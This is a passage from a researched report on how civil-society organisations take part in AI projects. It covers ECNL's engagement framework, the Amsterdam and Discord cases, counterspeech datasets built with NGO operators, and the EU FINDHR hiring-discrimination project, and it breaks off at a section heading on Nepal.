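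Amsterdam has more results than Discord, but the participants there were residents speaking for themselves. The trial is evidence for involving affected people directly, with a CSO advising the city, and offers little evidence of what a CSO achieves in their place. A city also differs from a company in many other ways. ECNL's claim that residents' trust increased needs some caution because ECNL is reporting on its own framework.

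### When the organisation joins

ECNL recommends involving outsiders before the design stage, while the developer is still working out whether anyone needs the system. In a grant-funded project, that means involving them before the team submits its proposal, because the proposal fixes the tasks and the budget. The people Lin and colleagues interviewed also wanted to take part from the first ideas onwards.

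Involving a charity at the proposal stage is difficult because usually nobody pays for this work. Many proposals also fail, so the charity could spend a week on a project that never starts. The team could ask only for one meeting and one reading of the draft, or pay for the charity's time from other funds. Early participants also have less to react to, as ECNL found at Discord, so it might help to bring two or three rough alternatives, including one without AI.

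After that, the important dates are when choices become hard to undo. For the hiring tool, these would be when the team chooses which facts about applicants to use, sets their weights, and signs contracts with employers for a trial. An organisation that joins a month after the weights survey is late, even if the project has two years left.

Involving people throughout added months to the usual schedule in Amsterdam, and the impression persisted that it was slowing development down. The city saved some time by continuing to build during the consultation, but developers who do this may grow attached to what they've built and become reluctant to change it.

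### What the organisation is paid

ECNL advises developers to pay civil-society groups as well as individual participants. Project budgets often allow for a speaker's fee or a gift card but not for an organisation's working hours. Suppose the hiring project asks a charity to send two advisers to four half-day workshops:

| Task | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Attending (2 people × 4 workshops × 4 hours) | 32 |
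| Preparing (2 people × 4 workshops × 2 hours) | 16 |
| Reading three drafts (3 hours each) | 9 |
| Contacting clients and answering their questions | 20 |
| Total | 77 |

If an hour costs the charity €45 including overheads, the work costs €3,465. A project that pays only for attendance covers €1,440 of this and leaves the charity to find the other €2,025. (The figures are invented, but the tasks are fairly typical.)

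Amsterdam set aside €30,000 for participation. At Discord, two foundations paid for ECNL's time, while the company paid for travel, venues, catering and participants' compensation. This kept ECNL financially independent of Discord, but it also meant that charitable money supported a commercial company's product development. A small advice charity probably couldn't find a foundation to pay for its time. ECNL suggests that developers spend on engagement in proportion to their revenue.

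Even with funding, the work can overload an organisation. ECNL, a small team, found that contacting participants, arranging logistics and handing out gift cards took up time it had wanted for the discussions. Of the 16 people Lin and colleagues interviewed, four had been given their AI project by their employer as part of their existing duties. They hoped it would reduce their manual work. In the FP7 projects, paperwork was hardest on small organisations, which rarely have staff for it. A university can take over much of the administration and ask how many other projects the organisation is advising.

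The timing of payment also affects the charity's independence. If the charity gets its whole fee at the end, it could lose a lot of money by criticising the project or leaving early. Paying it at the start of each stage reduces that pressure.

### Which decisions it can change

ECNL tells developers to explain before they start what participants can and can't change, so that people can decide whether to take part. A phrase like "the charity will provide input" doesn't do this. The hiring project could instead list its decisions:

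| Decision | The charity's say | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which facts about applicants the tool may use | Joint decision | Before the team sets the weights |
| How the tool words a rejection | Advice, followed by a test with applicants | Before the trial |
| Which employers join the trial | May rule out an employer it is in dispute with | Before contracts are signed |
| What the team publishes | Comments, and a right to add a dissenting note | Two weeks before submission |

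Without such a list, an organisation may discover the limits of its role too late. A CSO member in a water management project told Contamin and colleagues that only three of the ten topics were theirs, and that those three stayed marginal. ECNL could only make recommendations to Discord, but it thought that talking directly to engineers gave it more influence than talking to public-relations staff would have.

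A contract can also bind companies that join later. Amsterdam's public tender for AI suppliers, for example, required them to allow for participants' input.

Organisations can also have too much influence. Contamin and colleagues found that CSOs were most active in research on controversial subjects, where researchers sometimes risked just carrying out the organisation's wishes. Some organisations also pursued narrow local interests. An anti-discrimination group can reasonably help choose what the project investigates, but if the tests show that the tool treats older applicants fairly, the researchers have to be free to report it.

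### Whether it can stop the project

Among the CONSIDER types, only CSO-driven projects gave the organisation a strong veto. ECNL says participants need to be able to refuse or dispute, and that engagement may lead a developer to discontinue a product whose risks it can't reduce, but the framework doesn't set out a formal veto. In Amsterdam, members of the focus group asked whether the scanning vehicle should exist at all. The city let them discuss this and look at less intrusive alternatives, then carried on with a modified version.

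The argument for a veto is that an organisation without one can only advise, however serious its objection. But a veto would let an unelected charity block a tool that most applicants would welcome. Several weaker powers avoid this problem. The charity could have the right to leave, withdraw its name and publish its reasons. The team could also promise to answer any serious objection in writing before starting the next stage.

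The researchers and the organisation could also agree in advance on conditions for stopping the trial. For example, they could agree to end it if equally qualified applicants over 50 receive the label "Negative" at more than 1.2 times the rate of younger ones. Such a condition applies regardless of who objects or how strongly, but it covers only the problems that somebody foresaw.

Recent research suggests that objections help to stop some AI systems, but usually late. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Stakeholder feedback contributed to about half of the decisions (the paper gives both 48 and 45). Much of it was public backlash, criticism from advocacy groups or investigative journalism, rather than advice developers had requested. Of the 91 systems, 77 (85%) were already in use when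 they were abandoned, and only 5% ended at the proposal stage.

The database had 2,109 entries, so even among controversial systems only about 4% were abandoned. The study can't show how often objections succeed, because it examined why systems were abandoned and didn't count objections that developers ignored. One lead researcher coded the reasons from public reports, which may not reveal what happened inside the company.

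To learn about earlier decisions, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build or oversee AI systems. Respondents described 12 abandoned systems, most of which were never deployed. Stakeholder feedback was a factor in abandoning six of them, but technical and other development problems were a factor in 11. Respondents named five more systems they thought should have been abandoned, and for two of these, stakeholder feedback had been a reason to stop. Few respondents reported any formal process for deciding whether to build a system.

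An organisation that wants to stop a project may do well to argue that the project won't work or will cost too much, as well as that it is unfair. Chappidi and Singh note that when Stanford withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of spreading misinformation, its spokesperson mentioned the cost of maintaining the model and not the ethical concerns.

It can be hard to tell what an organisation's objection achieved. Amsterdam's Participation Council, made up of welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on Slimme Check, an algorithm for deciding which welfare applications needed further investigation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council's input was valuable and the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but this doesn't establish that the council's input led to that decision.

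Stopped projects can also restart. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the software. Malta suspended a video surveillance programme and appointed a new board for it years later. One respondent's organisation had dropped a system for identifying high-risk labour operations and would reconsider it "if we have close partnership with front line organisations". The agreement should specify who keeps the code and data if a project stops, and whether the organisation has a say in restarting it.

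### Who controls the data

Researchers may want an organisation as a partner mainly for its data. One interviewee told Lin and colleagues that an academic team had come across the organisation's datasets online and then proposed a migration project that would use them. The researchers get a publication from such a project, so the organisation should ask what it will get.

ECNL covers privacy, security and the removal of data, but not ownership. For the hiring project, the agreement would have to settle at least who keeps the workshop recordings, whether the charity can use the finished dataset and model for free, and whether the developers can sell a product based on them. The charity may not be allowed to hand over case files at all, because its clients gave their details to get advice, not to train software. Anonymised summaries are safer, though the details of an unusual case can still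 identify someone.

A promise to remove someone's data is hard to keep once a model has been trained on it. Even after the person's record is deleted, the model may retain some of its influence, and the surest remedy is to retrain the model without that record. One researcher quoted by ECNL wants developers to be able to remove data so completely that it has no lasting effect. A small project may not be able to afford retraining, but it can set a date after which data can no longer be removed, and tell people the date before they contribute.

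### How results return to the organisation

Organisations often don't learn what happened to their advice. Lindsey Andersen of Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, told ECNL that this is sometimes because the staff who run a consultation aren't on the product team and, once it ends, don't hear what the engineers did either. The agreement can name one person on the development team who has to report back.

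Amsterdam's team sent participants a summary after every meeting. Each summary recorded their concerns word for word and either linked each concern to a design decision or explained why the team couldn't follow the suggestion. ECNL also recommends letting participants respond to these explanations before the system goes into use, since a developer may have misunderstood the point.

Organisations and researchers may need results in different forms and at different times. A paper published 18 months after the last workshop is little use to a charity that wants to respond to a government consultation next month. The research team could give the charity a two-page summary as soon as the results are reliable, and permission to quote it. If the project produces a paper but no working tool, as in most of the partnerships that Lin and colleagues studied, the summary may be the only thing the charity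 can use.

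## A worked case: charities and software that answers online abuse

*Counterspeech* means replying to online abuse instead of deleting it. *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which someone claims that every Muslim is a potential terrorist, and the reply is that every Muslim is also a potential "peacemaker, doctor, philanthropist". Some charities train people, usually called operators, to write such replies. Researchers have worked with these charities for years on software that drafts replies. They documented fairly precisely who did what, so this field is a good place to see what organisations contribute in practice.

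Operators are the end users of such software, and the people under attack are affected persons who may never see it. If researchers ask operators what would comfort a Muslim woman after an attack, the operators answer as proxies for her, unless they have been through such an attack themselves.

### A gap between researchers and organisations

Parker and Ruths (2023), in *Is hate speech detection the solution the world wants?*, searched two large databases and found that almost 90% of computing papers on hate speech or offensive language dealt only with automated detection. They then read 35 texts in which governments, non-profits and platforms discussed how to respond to hate speech. For each text, they noted who played the villain, the victim, the detector, the responder and the "governor", who sets the rules.

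Automated detection hardly came up outside the platforms' own texts, and even platforms relied heavily on users' reports. Non-profits wrote mostly about harm to individuals, but the harm usually came from a government or platform that censored or monitored people, and less often from the person who wrote the abuse. A charity that worries about censorship may well prefer counterspeech to a better deletion tool.

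*What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (2024) also reports that policymakers and non-profits make minimal use of this research. In *Stronger Together*, Wong (2025) concludes that detection may not be meeting the needs of "target communities". Both rely partly on Parker and Ruths, whose 35 texts were laws, policies, reports and statements. Such texts are good evidence of what institutions discuss, but they show what people under attack need only if the institutions represent those people accurately.

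### How operators wrote the replies

Chung and colleagues wanted examples from which software could learn to answer attacks on Muslims in English, French and Italian. They worked with Stop Hate UK, the Collectif contre l'islamophobie en France and the Italian section of Amnesty International. The organisations' expertise entered the CONAN dataset at several points:

1. Two trainers per language wrote about 50 short attacks that covered the usual arguments against Islam.
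2. Operators met on the organisations' premises, around 20 at a time, for sessions of about three hours. They wrote up to five replies to each attack, or invented both the attack and the replies.
3. They followed guidelines that their organisations already used, such as citing credible evidence and being careful with sarcasm. The researchers also asked them not to overthink, because the software needed many examples.
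4. Three hired non-experts reworded each attack twice, translated the French and Italian material into English, and labelled the topics and types of reply.
5. The trainers checked this new material in their own language.

At least 111 operators produced 4,078 pairs of attack and reply, spending about eight minutes on each reply. Rewording and translation raised the total to 15,024 pairs, but every reply still came from an operator.

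All of this was simulated, because publishing operators' real replies would have let abusers search for the text and find the accounts behind it. The drawback was that the attacks had no real author, audience or victim.

The operators' training seems to have made a difference. *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* (Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini, 2020) classified 100 replies from each of three sources. Half of the replies from social media were hostile. Paid crowdworkers wrote no hostile replies, but 76% of theirs merely denounced the post. Only 10% of the operators' replies did that, and most of the rest of theirs used facts or more developed arguments. The comparison favours the operators somewhat, since one of its criteria was whether replies met the organisations' own guidelines, and a reply that meets them may not help the person attacked.

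Operators also differed from one another. Chung and colleagues asked three annotators which replies by four men and four women they would use. The annotators said they would use 47% of the replies by someone of their own gender and 32% of the others. Eight writers and three judges are too few to say much about gender, but the result is a reason not to treat "the NGO reply" as uniform. The published profile of the operators gives their age, gender and education but not their religion, so readers can't tell how many of those who answered attacks on Muslims were Muslim.

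### From operators to student interns

Eight minutes per reply is slow, so the researchers used GPT-2, an early language model, to produce drafts. Tekiroğlu and colleagues had five operators from Stop Hate UK accept, edit or discard its output. The operators' time for each usable pair of abusive message and reply fell from 480 seconds to 76. It fell to 49 seconds when non-experts first filtered the output, keeping only pairs that two of them considered suitable, but this filtering took about 700 seconds of the non-experts' time per pair. The filtering also favoured bland replies such as "This is not true."

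Later dataset projects relied even less on operators. For *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* (Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues, 2021), 20 experts from two organisations wrote 880 pairs about nine groups, including Jews, migrants and disabled people. GPT-2 drafted the rest, and three student interns edited its drafts. For *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*, Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022) collected whole conversations and asked two operators with over ten years' experience to write the first 222.

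| Dataset | Operators wrote | Who produced the rest | Operators' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CONAN (Chung and colleagues) | 4,078 pairs | Non-experts reworded attacks and translated | 27% of pairs, all original replies |
| Multi-Target CONAN (Fanton and colleagues) | 880 pairs | GPT-2 drafted, interns edited | 18% of 5,000 pairs |
| DIALOCONAN (Bonaldi and colleagues) | 222 dialogues | Software combined, reworded or drafted text, interns edited | About 7% of just over 3,000 dialogues |

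To prepare for the 2021 dataset, the interns trained for two weeks, read the organisations' guidelines and all 880 pairs, and discussed a practice session with an operator. But most of the data now reflected the organisations' knowledge second-hand.

Fanton and colleagues retrained GPT-2 several times on the growing dataset, which included the model's own edited output. The share of drafts the interns accepted rose from 37% to 61%, but the replies became more repetitive, and some of the groups under attack came to dominate the data while others slowly disappeared from it. The acceptance rate did not measure these problems. The researchers noticed them and tried several remedies, such as telling the model which group to write about.

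Operators had a larger role in testing a finished tool. Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2021), in *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages*, gave 112 volunteer operators in three countries a platform for monitoring anti-Muslim posts on Twitter. For 62 of them, chosen at random, it also suggested replies from the CONAN data. The suggestions significantly reduced the time operators needed to write a reply, and their average satisfaction with the suggestions was 6.85 out of 10. Some said they would use a suggestion as a template but not post it word for word. This was a user study of the operators, but the researchers didn't ask Muslims who had been attacked what they thought of the replies. The operators also said they would need longer to judge whether the platform helped against Islamophobia.

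### What 74 papers did next

*Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 74 computing papers on counterspeech, found through a bibliography search in March 2025. Nearly half took their attacks or replies from an existing dataset, and 66% of those used one from the CONAN family. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) still calls CONAN a "cornerstone".

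Reusing existing datasets costs little and spares operators from reading more abuse. But the data are getting old, and abusers keep changing their wording to get past moderation software. Newer language models may also have been trained on these datasets, so they could simply be reproducing those replies when researchers test them. Dinkar and colleagues call this problem speculative.

In 26 of the papers, the authors or other academics annotated or judged the replies. According to the review's tables, only nine papers involved workers from NGOs or other civil-society organisations. Dinkar and colleagues applied the modes of participation to the field and found six papers that consulted people and four that perhaps went as far as including them.

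Some papers use "expert" for NGO workers, to distinguish them from crowdworkers, but many use it for professional translators or for people who know computer science or linguistics, sometimes the authors themselves. A reader who sees "experts rated the replies" therefore has to check whether these experts had ever answered real abuse.

Even the count of nine is generous. DIALOCONAN is included because of two operators, and the review attributes editing by student interns to NGO workers. In another of the nine, most interviewees were volunteers whom an NGO had introduced to the researchers.

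Jones and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, used crowdworkers partly because they had no direct access to operators. Dinkar and colleagues name funding as another barrier.

### Five organisations on gender-based violence

Dinkar and colleagues also ran focus groups with five UK organisations that deal with online gender-based violence. They chose this subject because they already had contacts in the field. End Violence Against Women is a coalition that lobbies the government. Glitch campaigns against online abuse, especially abuse of Black women. Amina runs a helpline for Muslim and minority ethnic women. Scottish Women's Aid, which advises victims of domestic abuse, was represented by a specialist in financial and online abuse. The Compass Centre supports survivors of sexual violence in a rural area, and its participants were young activists who were survivors themselves.

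The researchers began by explaining what AI-generated counterspeech was. They then showed real abusive posts, mainly from X, asked open questions about the best way to respond, and mostly listened and took notes. They paid the organisations for the time spent in the groups, after asking their contacts for the standard rate for such expertise.

The participants wanted to know a lot about a post before they answered it:

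| Question about the post | Why it matters for the reply |
| --- | --- |
| When did it appear? | A reply to an old post can bring it new attention |
| How many people have seen or shared it? | This helps to decide whether a reply is worth the risk |
| How many followers does the abuser have? | A prominent abuser may call for a different tone |
| Does the abuser know the target? | An acquaintance may be spreading lies or private images to isolate her |
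| What type of abuse is it? | One persistent harasser differs from a crowd that attacks at once |
| Whom should the reply address? | Abuser, target and bystanders need different things |

Datasets contained almost none of this. About 43% of the papers in the review didn't mention which group the hate speech was aimed at, and Dinkar and colleagues knew of no dataset that recorded whom a reply addressed. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025), which appeared after their search, partly fills that gap with a label for replies addressed to the abuser. However, its "target" label is for replies that defend the group under attack, not for replies addressed to a victim.

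The organisations' advice also conflicts with CONAN in places. CONAN's guidelines warn that sarcasm can antagonise people, whereas participants from End Violence Against Women and the Compass Centre favoured sarcasm or shaming against abusers with a large following. Some charities have a strict policy of not engaging with abusers, so they could hardly have contributed to CONAN, where operators mostly answer the abuser. The organisations a team happens to know therefore partly determine what counts as expert counterspeech.

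Staff can probably answer most of the questions in the table, but how it feels to receive a reply is a question for people who have been attacked. Only the Compass Centre group took part specifically as survivors. Its members agreed unanimously that software should disclose that it wrote a reply. They also agreed that it shouldn't pose as a woman, because abusers might take the message less seriously. They disagreed about whether it should pose as a man or avoid gender, which a single spokesperson might not have mentioned.

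### Turning a request into data

The request about followers is easy to turn into a dataset field. Suppose somebody posts, "Women should stay off the pitch and in the kitchen." (The post, replies and numbers here are invented.)

| Field | Old record | New record, prominent abuser | New record, obscure abuser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | "Women should stay off the pitch…" | Same | Same |
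| Group under attack | Women | Women | Women |
| Abuser's followers at the time | Not recorded | 250,000 | 60 |
| Reply | "Women's matches fill stadiums. What is your objection?" | "A quarter of a million followers, and this is your best material?" | "Would you tell your sister that if she wanted to play?" |

The new field matters because the attack is identical in both new records. Suppose operators would use sarcasm in 80% of replies to prominent abusers and 10% of replies to obscure ones, and half of the posts come from each group. A model trained without the follower count will see sarcasm in 45% of its examples (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), but it will have no information about when to use it. It will tend to be sarcastic with obscure abusers more than four times as often as the operators would be. A model trained with the count can learn a different rate for each group.

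Nobody can simply add follower counts to CONAN, because trainers and operators invented the attacks in it. Operators would have to write new replies, either to invented posts with invented follower counts or to real posts, at the risk of exposing their accounts. Follower count is also an imperfect measure of the difference participants described between a prominent abuser and a young person at risk of radicalisation, since an account with 60 followers could just as well belong to a man of 55.

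The abuser's relation to the target would be much harder to record, because a platform has no record that an account belongs to, for example, the target's former husband. That information would have to come from her, or perhaps her caseworker, so collecting it would require her consent and a way to store it safely.

Dinkar and colleagues didn't build such a dataset or test whether the extra fields improve replies. Their focus groups show which facts five organisations in one country consider before they respond to one kind of abuse. An organisation that answers antisemitism might ask for other facts. A direct test would have operators write replies with and without the extra information, then ask people who had experienced such abuse which reply they would have wanted.

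None of the studies described here asked people who had been attacked whether a reply had helped them. Replies might also do harm. *Echoes of Discord* (2025), which examined conversations on Reddit, describes how a reply can provoke an abuser into posting more hate, and notes that the effect of machine-written replies on real platforms was unknown.

### Experienced counterspeakers and ordinary users

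People experienced in answering online abuse may also want different software from everyone else. Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024), in *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, interviewed ten activists who had answered online hate for between two and ten years. A partner NGO introduced the researchers to the activists, half of whom lived in the United States and the rest in five other countries. The researchers also surveyed 342 ordinary social media users through a paid crowdwork platform. Of these, 70% had responded to hate speech at least once, but only 8% did so often.

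The two groups differed most on how much the software should do. Activists wanted help finding hate speech, which could take one of them up to two hours, but they wanted to control what happened next. The ordinary users varied more in what they wanted and were more open to full automation. Some wanted software to reply for them anonymously, or to deal with the hateful messages that came back.

Activists and survey participants also differed somewhat in their motives. Activists largely saw counterspeech as a moral duty, and several drew strength or friendship from it. Some survey participants shared the sense of duty, while others thought people should be free to say what they wanted. If a machine takes over the writing, activists lose something valuable, though people who find the task frightening or tedious may be glad to hand it over.

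Both groups worried that machine-written replies would seem insincere and doubted that AI had enough empathy. An activist in Cameroon added that AI learns from Western data, but hate speech in Cameroon differs from that in the United States.

The methods may explain part of the difference between the groups. Activists talked at length, whereas the survey took a median of eight minutes and included a list of possible tools to tick. The survey participants were also 98% American and 83% white, which is a serious limitation in a study of hate speech. Both groups answered in 2023, when people had less experience of AI writing than they do now.

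The survey also casts doubt on the purpose of most counterspeech software. Of the 330 people who had seen hate speech online, 73% had at some point not responded because they thought it would make no difference, 31% because they feared anger or threats, and only 22% because they didn't know what to say. A tool that drafts replies helps mainly with the last of these problems. Operators might not have pointed this out, since they have already decided replying is worth their time.

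## Using organisations to reach affected people: a study of hiring in seven countries

The ten activists spoke to researchers themselves about responding to online hate, but an NGO had introduced them. In other projects, the organisation also lends a room or runs the sessions. Researchers can then ask applicants what they think instead of guessing, but the organisation can still affect who takes part and how freely they talk.

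### How AI projects find participants

Kim and colleagues found that 22 of 37 participatory AI projects had recruited through organisations. Of the 37 projects, 24 involved people who use the system, 23 involved people who supply or label data, and only 14 (38%) involved decision subjects.

The appendix names the projects in each category, so the two counts can be combined. Of the 14 projects with decision subjects, 12 recruited through organisations, compared with 10 of the other 23. Six of the 14 have no other recruitment route on record. This suggests that researchers who want to meet decision subjects depend on organisations more than other researchers do. The evidence is fairly rough, because these organisations are not all CSOs, and a project may have used one to find people other than decision subjects. Kim and colleagues also chose the 37 projects for variety, so the proportions don't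 describe AI research in general.

For 20 of the 37 projects, the published account omits how at least one group was recruited, though another list in the same appendix includes only five such projects. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a newer public atlas with 131 records of participatory AI and still reports gaps in documentation.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal networks. Approaching strangers worked less well. A colleague of one interviewee emailed dozens of local non-profits and formed no partnerships. Another interviewee made cold calls despite the poor odds, because researchers who stay too close to their own circles end up "talking to the same people with the same interests". A third regretted leaving out one group of stakeholders and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none, though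 including them might have added years to the study.

A project's participants therefore often come through two sets of contacts, the researchers' and the organisation's. The interviews have the same problem, because Kim and colleagues approached ten researchers they already knew of and interviewed the five who agreed. They didn't interview any community groups, which might have described the researchers less favourably.

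### The FINDHR project

FINDHR (Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation) was an EU-funded project on software that filters or ranks job applicants. It ran from November 2022 to January 2026. *Intersectional* discrimination arises from a combination of characteristics, such as being both a migrant and over 55.

The project combined technical research with interviews and group discussions, and mostly assigned the two kinds of work to different partners. The table draws on CORDIS's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*, a progress report covering work to April 2024, and on the partners' own accounts.

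| Work | Main partners |
| --- | --- |
| Fairer ranking methods | University of Amsterdam |
| Explanations of the software's results | University of Pisa |
| Artificial CVs for testing | Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Barcelona |
| Legal analysis | Radboud University |
| Auditing methods | Eticas, an auditing firm |
| Demonstrations in industry | Adevinta and Randstad, two companies in the recruitment business |
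| Research with people at risk of discrimination | WIDE+, a European women's network, and PRAKSIS, a Greek NGO |

Trade unions may have been represented in the consortium at first. Helming, in *Help us fight injustice in hiring!*, lists the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) among the partners, but the progress report doesn't. Without ETUC, the consortium had no partner that workers' organisations had chosen to speak for workers. The two NGOs had no such mandate, but FINDHR relied on them more to find applicants than to speak for them.

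### Sessions with 167 people

WIDE+ coordinated what it calls participatory action research, which means studying a problem with the people who have it, in order to change it. Its *Participatory Action Research in Europe around Algorithmic Tools in Hiring Processes* (2026) reports on sessions and surveys in Albania, Bulgaria, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Serbia with 167 people who face a higher risk of discrimination when they apply for work.

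Each country had a research team and a local host association, such as PRAKSIS in Greece and impactmania in Germany. The project partners, particularly four research institutions and Eticas, contributed to the session script and survey questions. The local teams and hosts then ran the sessions, documented them and analysed the results, and WIDE+ combined the findings with help from PRAKSIS.

This arrangement probably made the questions more relevant to the technical work. It also meant that the universities heard from applicants largely through the hosts' notes and analysis. One editor wrote parts of the country reports, especially the overall conclusions, to keep the chapters consistent. If the Albanian and Dutch chapters reach similar conclusions, they are therefore not entirely independent evidence.

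The project had 167 participants, about 24 per country, and looked for people at high risk. Its results can therefore show what happens to such applicants but not how often it happens to applicants in general.

In Greece, the host organisation PRAKSIS held discussions with groups that included former prisoners, homeless people, refugees, Roma people and people aged 56 to 65, according to WIDE+'s *Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025). A university advertising for "job applicants" would be unlikely to reach many of these people. PRAKSIS also held discussions with professionals.

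### What participants reported

Many participants across the seven countries felt powerless. *Project "FINDHR"* (2022, updated 2025), a project page by the digital-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes qualified people who applied repeatedly and received only automated rejections. The rejections often arrived outside working hours, which participants took as a sign that no human had read their applications.

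A rejection at three in the morning is weaker evidence of an automated decision than it seems, because software may be sending out a decision that a recruiter made the previous afternoon. Applicants can't tell which happened, and researchers need records of many applications to detect a pattern. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) discusses a study of this kind, which examined decisions position by position and found that tools from a few vendors can reject the same applicants repeatedly, with "clear racial disparities".

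Participants are a much better source on their own behaviour. Some had changed their names, or the spelling, to sound "more Western". Others had retouched their photos to look older or younger, or played down their experience so that software wouldn't filter them out as overqualified. impactmania reports that some candidates deleted senior jobs and language skills. Participants may have forgotten or concealed some changes, but an employer sees only the edited CV, and a charity knows about the edits only if a client mentions them.

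In Greece, job seekers and professionals strongly preferred face-to-face recruitment. Both groups thought employers might discriminate because of substance use, age, ethnicity, education, marital status, appearance or gender expression. They also wanted applicants to get an adequate explanation of the result and of the software's part in it. Job seekers added that vulnerable people need human support to apply through AI systems, and a large majority wanted programmes to help people understand and adapt to online interview software.

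WIDE+ and impactmania continued the work in a follow-on project, AIRISE. After the project's Berlin meeting in July 2026, WIDE+ wrote that it had "confirmed and deepened" FINDHR's findings. This is rather weak confirmation, since two of the same organisations arranged the meeting and many participants were not job seekers. Participants did describe a problem that no single applicant could observe. Recruiters use AI to cope with the number of applications, which lowers each applicant's chances. Applicants respond by using AI to send more applications, and recruiters then need even more automation.

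### Which findings reached the project's tools

The focus groups are most clearly linked to a manual for job seekers, *Reshaping your CV for Artificial Intelligence Screening Tools*. AlgorithmWatch states that it draws on them, and the manual's two authors also worked on the participatory research. The manual fits what the Greek participants asked for, although they were talking about interview software, not CVs.

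For FINDHR's other products, the connection is looser or can't be shown.

| Product | What partners state about a link | How far the link goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual for job seekers | It draws on the focus groups | Direct |
| Toolkits for developers, HR staff and policymakers | They condense the project's key results | Plausible, but the statement doesn't match findings to recommendations |
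| Ranking methods | Applicants' experiences were the "starting point" | No named finding that changed the software |
| Explanations of results | Consulting job seekers and recruiters is important | Fits the sessions, but the project had already planned this work |
| Guides to auditing, monitoring and software development | Social context matters as well as technology | No named finding |

The "starting point" claim comes from the University of Amsterdam, which describes applicants' frustration and then its own work on ranking. One of its researchers assessed which fairness methods recruiters could use and developed methods for candidates who belong to several minority groups. This work matches what participants cared about, but "intersectional" was in the project's name before the sessions took place, so the researchers would probably have worked on such candidates anyway.

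The dates don't settle the matter. CORDIS lists the auditing framework, the monitoring protocol and the software guide among results for the period to April 2024. The full report on the sessions came out in April 2026, after the project ended and seven months after WIDE+'s *How to counter algorithmic discrimination in hiring* (2025) announced the toolkits. But PRAKSIS presented its Greek findings publicly in July 2025, and partners could have discussed early results among themselves long before that.

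A guide could clearly show readers what the participants had contributed by recommending a specific test and crediting the sessions for it. For example, some participants had respelled their names, so developers could give the software the same CV under both spellings and count how often the CV's rank changes.

Greek participants strongly preferred to meet a person, but this finding had almost no chance of changing the software. WIDE+'s coordinator explained at the July 2025 roundtable that FINDHR took no position on whether employers should use AI in hiring. It looked for ways to reduce discrimination when they do. The sessions were therefore an add-on when it came to whether to automate at all, however carefully the hosts ran them.

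According to WIDE+, the manual helps applicants score better when software ranks them. That is useful to someone who urgently needs a job, but participants had complained about reshaping their CVs, and part of their identity, to suit an algorithm, and the manual teaches applicants to do this more skilfully. If every applicant followed it equally well, their relative positions might hardly change.

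### Donating a CV

FINDHR also let people contribute without attending a session. It asked the public to donate anonymised CVs and answer optional questions about sensitive characteristics. Helming explains that the project needed real CVs to test how unfairness gets into selection software, and would create artificial CVs from them. About 1,100 people responded.

Researchers at Universitat Pompeu Fabra used the artificial CVs to build a test set for hiring software, which WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025) calls a fairness benchmark. A developer can run the set through a ranking tool and check whether, for example, it ranks older women below similar younger men. Because the CVs describe people who don't exist, the project can share the data with much less risk to the donors.

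Donors needed no introduction from a charity, so this route avoids some of the host's influence. But they had to hear about the campaign, have a CV and trust the project with it, which probably excluded many of the people PRAKSIS met. WIDE+'s *Feminist Economic Literacy* page advertised the campaign in English, German, Spanish and Catalan. Most complete submissions were in Spanish, according to CORDIS, although Spain wasn't among the seven countries with sessions. A benchmark built on these CVs may be less reliable for a Bulgarian cleaner than for a Spanish office worker.

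The sessions also suggest a possible flaw in the donated data. If some donors had already deleted senior jobs or changed their names to get past screening software, the artificial CVs may reproduce those edits as if they were accurate details.

Donors had less say than participants in the sessions. They supplied CVs for a test that others designed, and donating a CV gave them no way to object to the test's purpose. In Kim and colleagues' terms they were "data creators", and the method suited what the project needed from them.

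### What a host controls

A host organisation can affect the results through its choice of whom to invite, even if it tells nobody what to say. Suppose an advice charity with 600 clients agrees to find 20 of them for a session about a hiring tool. An adviser skips people in crisis, people who would need an interpreter, a man who complained about the charity last year and anyone who rarely answers the phone. Each decision may be sensible, but the 20 who come will be mostly settled, talkative and on good terms with the charity. This adds to the bias from meeting only people who sought help.

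*Empowering Participation Within Structures of Dependency* (Gautam and Tatar, 2022) draws on earlier research to identify four places where power over a project is hard to see: the agenda, the choice of participants, the scope and the resources. In FINDHR, the partners shaped the questions, local teams and hosts organised the sessions, and whether to use AI was outside the project's scope. So a host was only one of several bodies that limited what applicants could contribute.

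Participants may also depend on the host for services. FINDHR's host in Serbia was Atina, an NGO that supports trafficking victims. In a 2019 UN Women interview, *In the words of Milica Gudović*, Gudović calls it the only organisation in Serbia that houses trafficked women and girls. Atina also helps them with legal problems, schooling and finding a job. If any of Atina's clients took part in FINDHR, they may have found it hard to refuse an invitation from the people who housed them, even if the staff would not have held it against them.

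Most of FINDHR's questions were about employers and their software, so participants had little reason to flatter the host. The Greek findings may include an exception. The roundtable report calls PRAKSIS's participants "beneficiaries", a word charities use for people who receive their services. These participants asked for human support and special programmes, the kind of help charities provide. The request may well have been sincere, since anyone without a computer could use such help, but a researcher would want to hear it in a session that no charity had arranged.

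At a mixed meeting like the one in Berlin, a job seeker might also be reluctant to criticise recruitment in front of employers who could hire them.

### Trafficking survivors in Nepal

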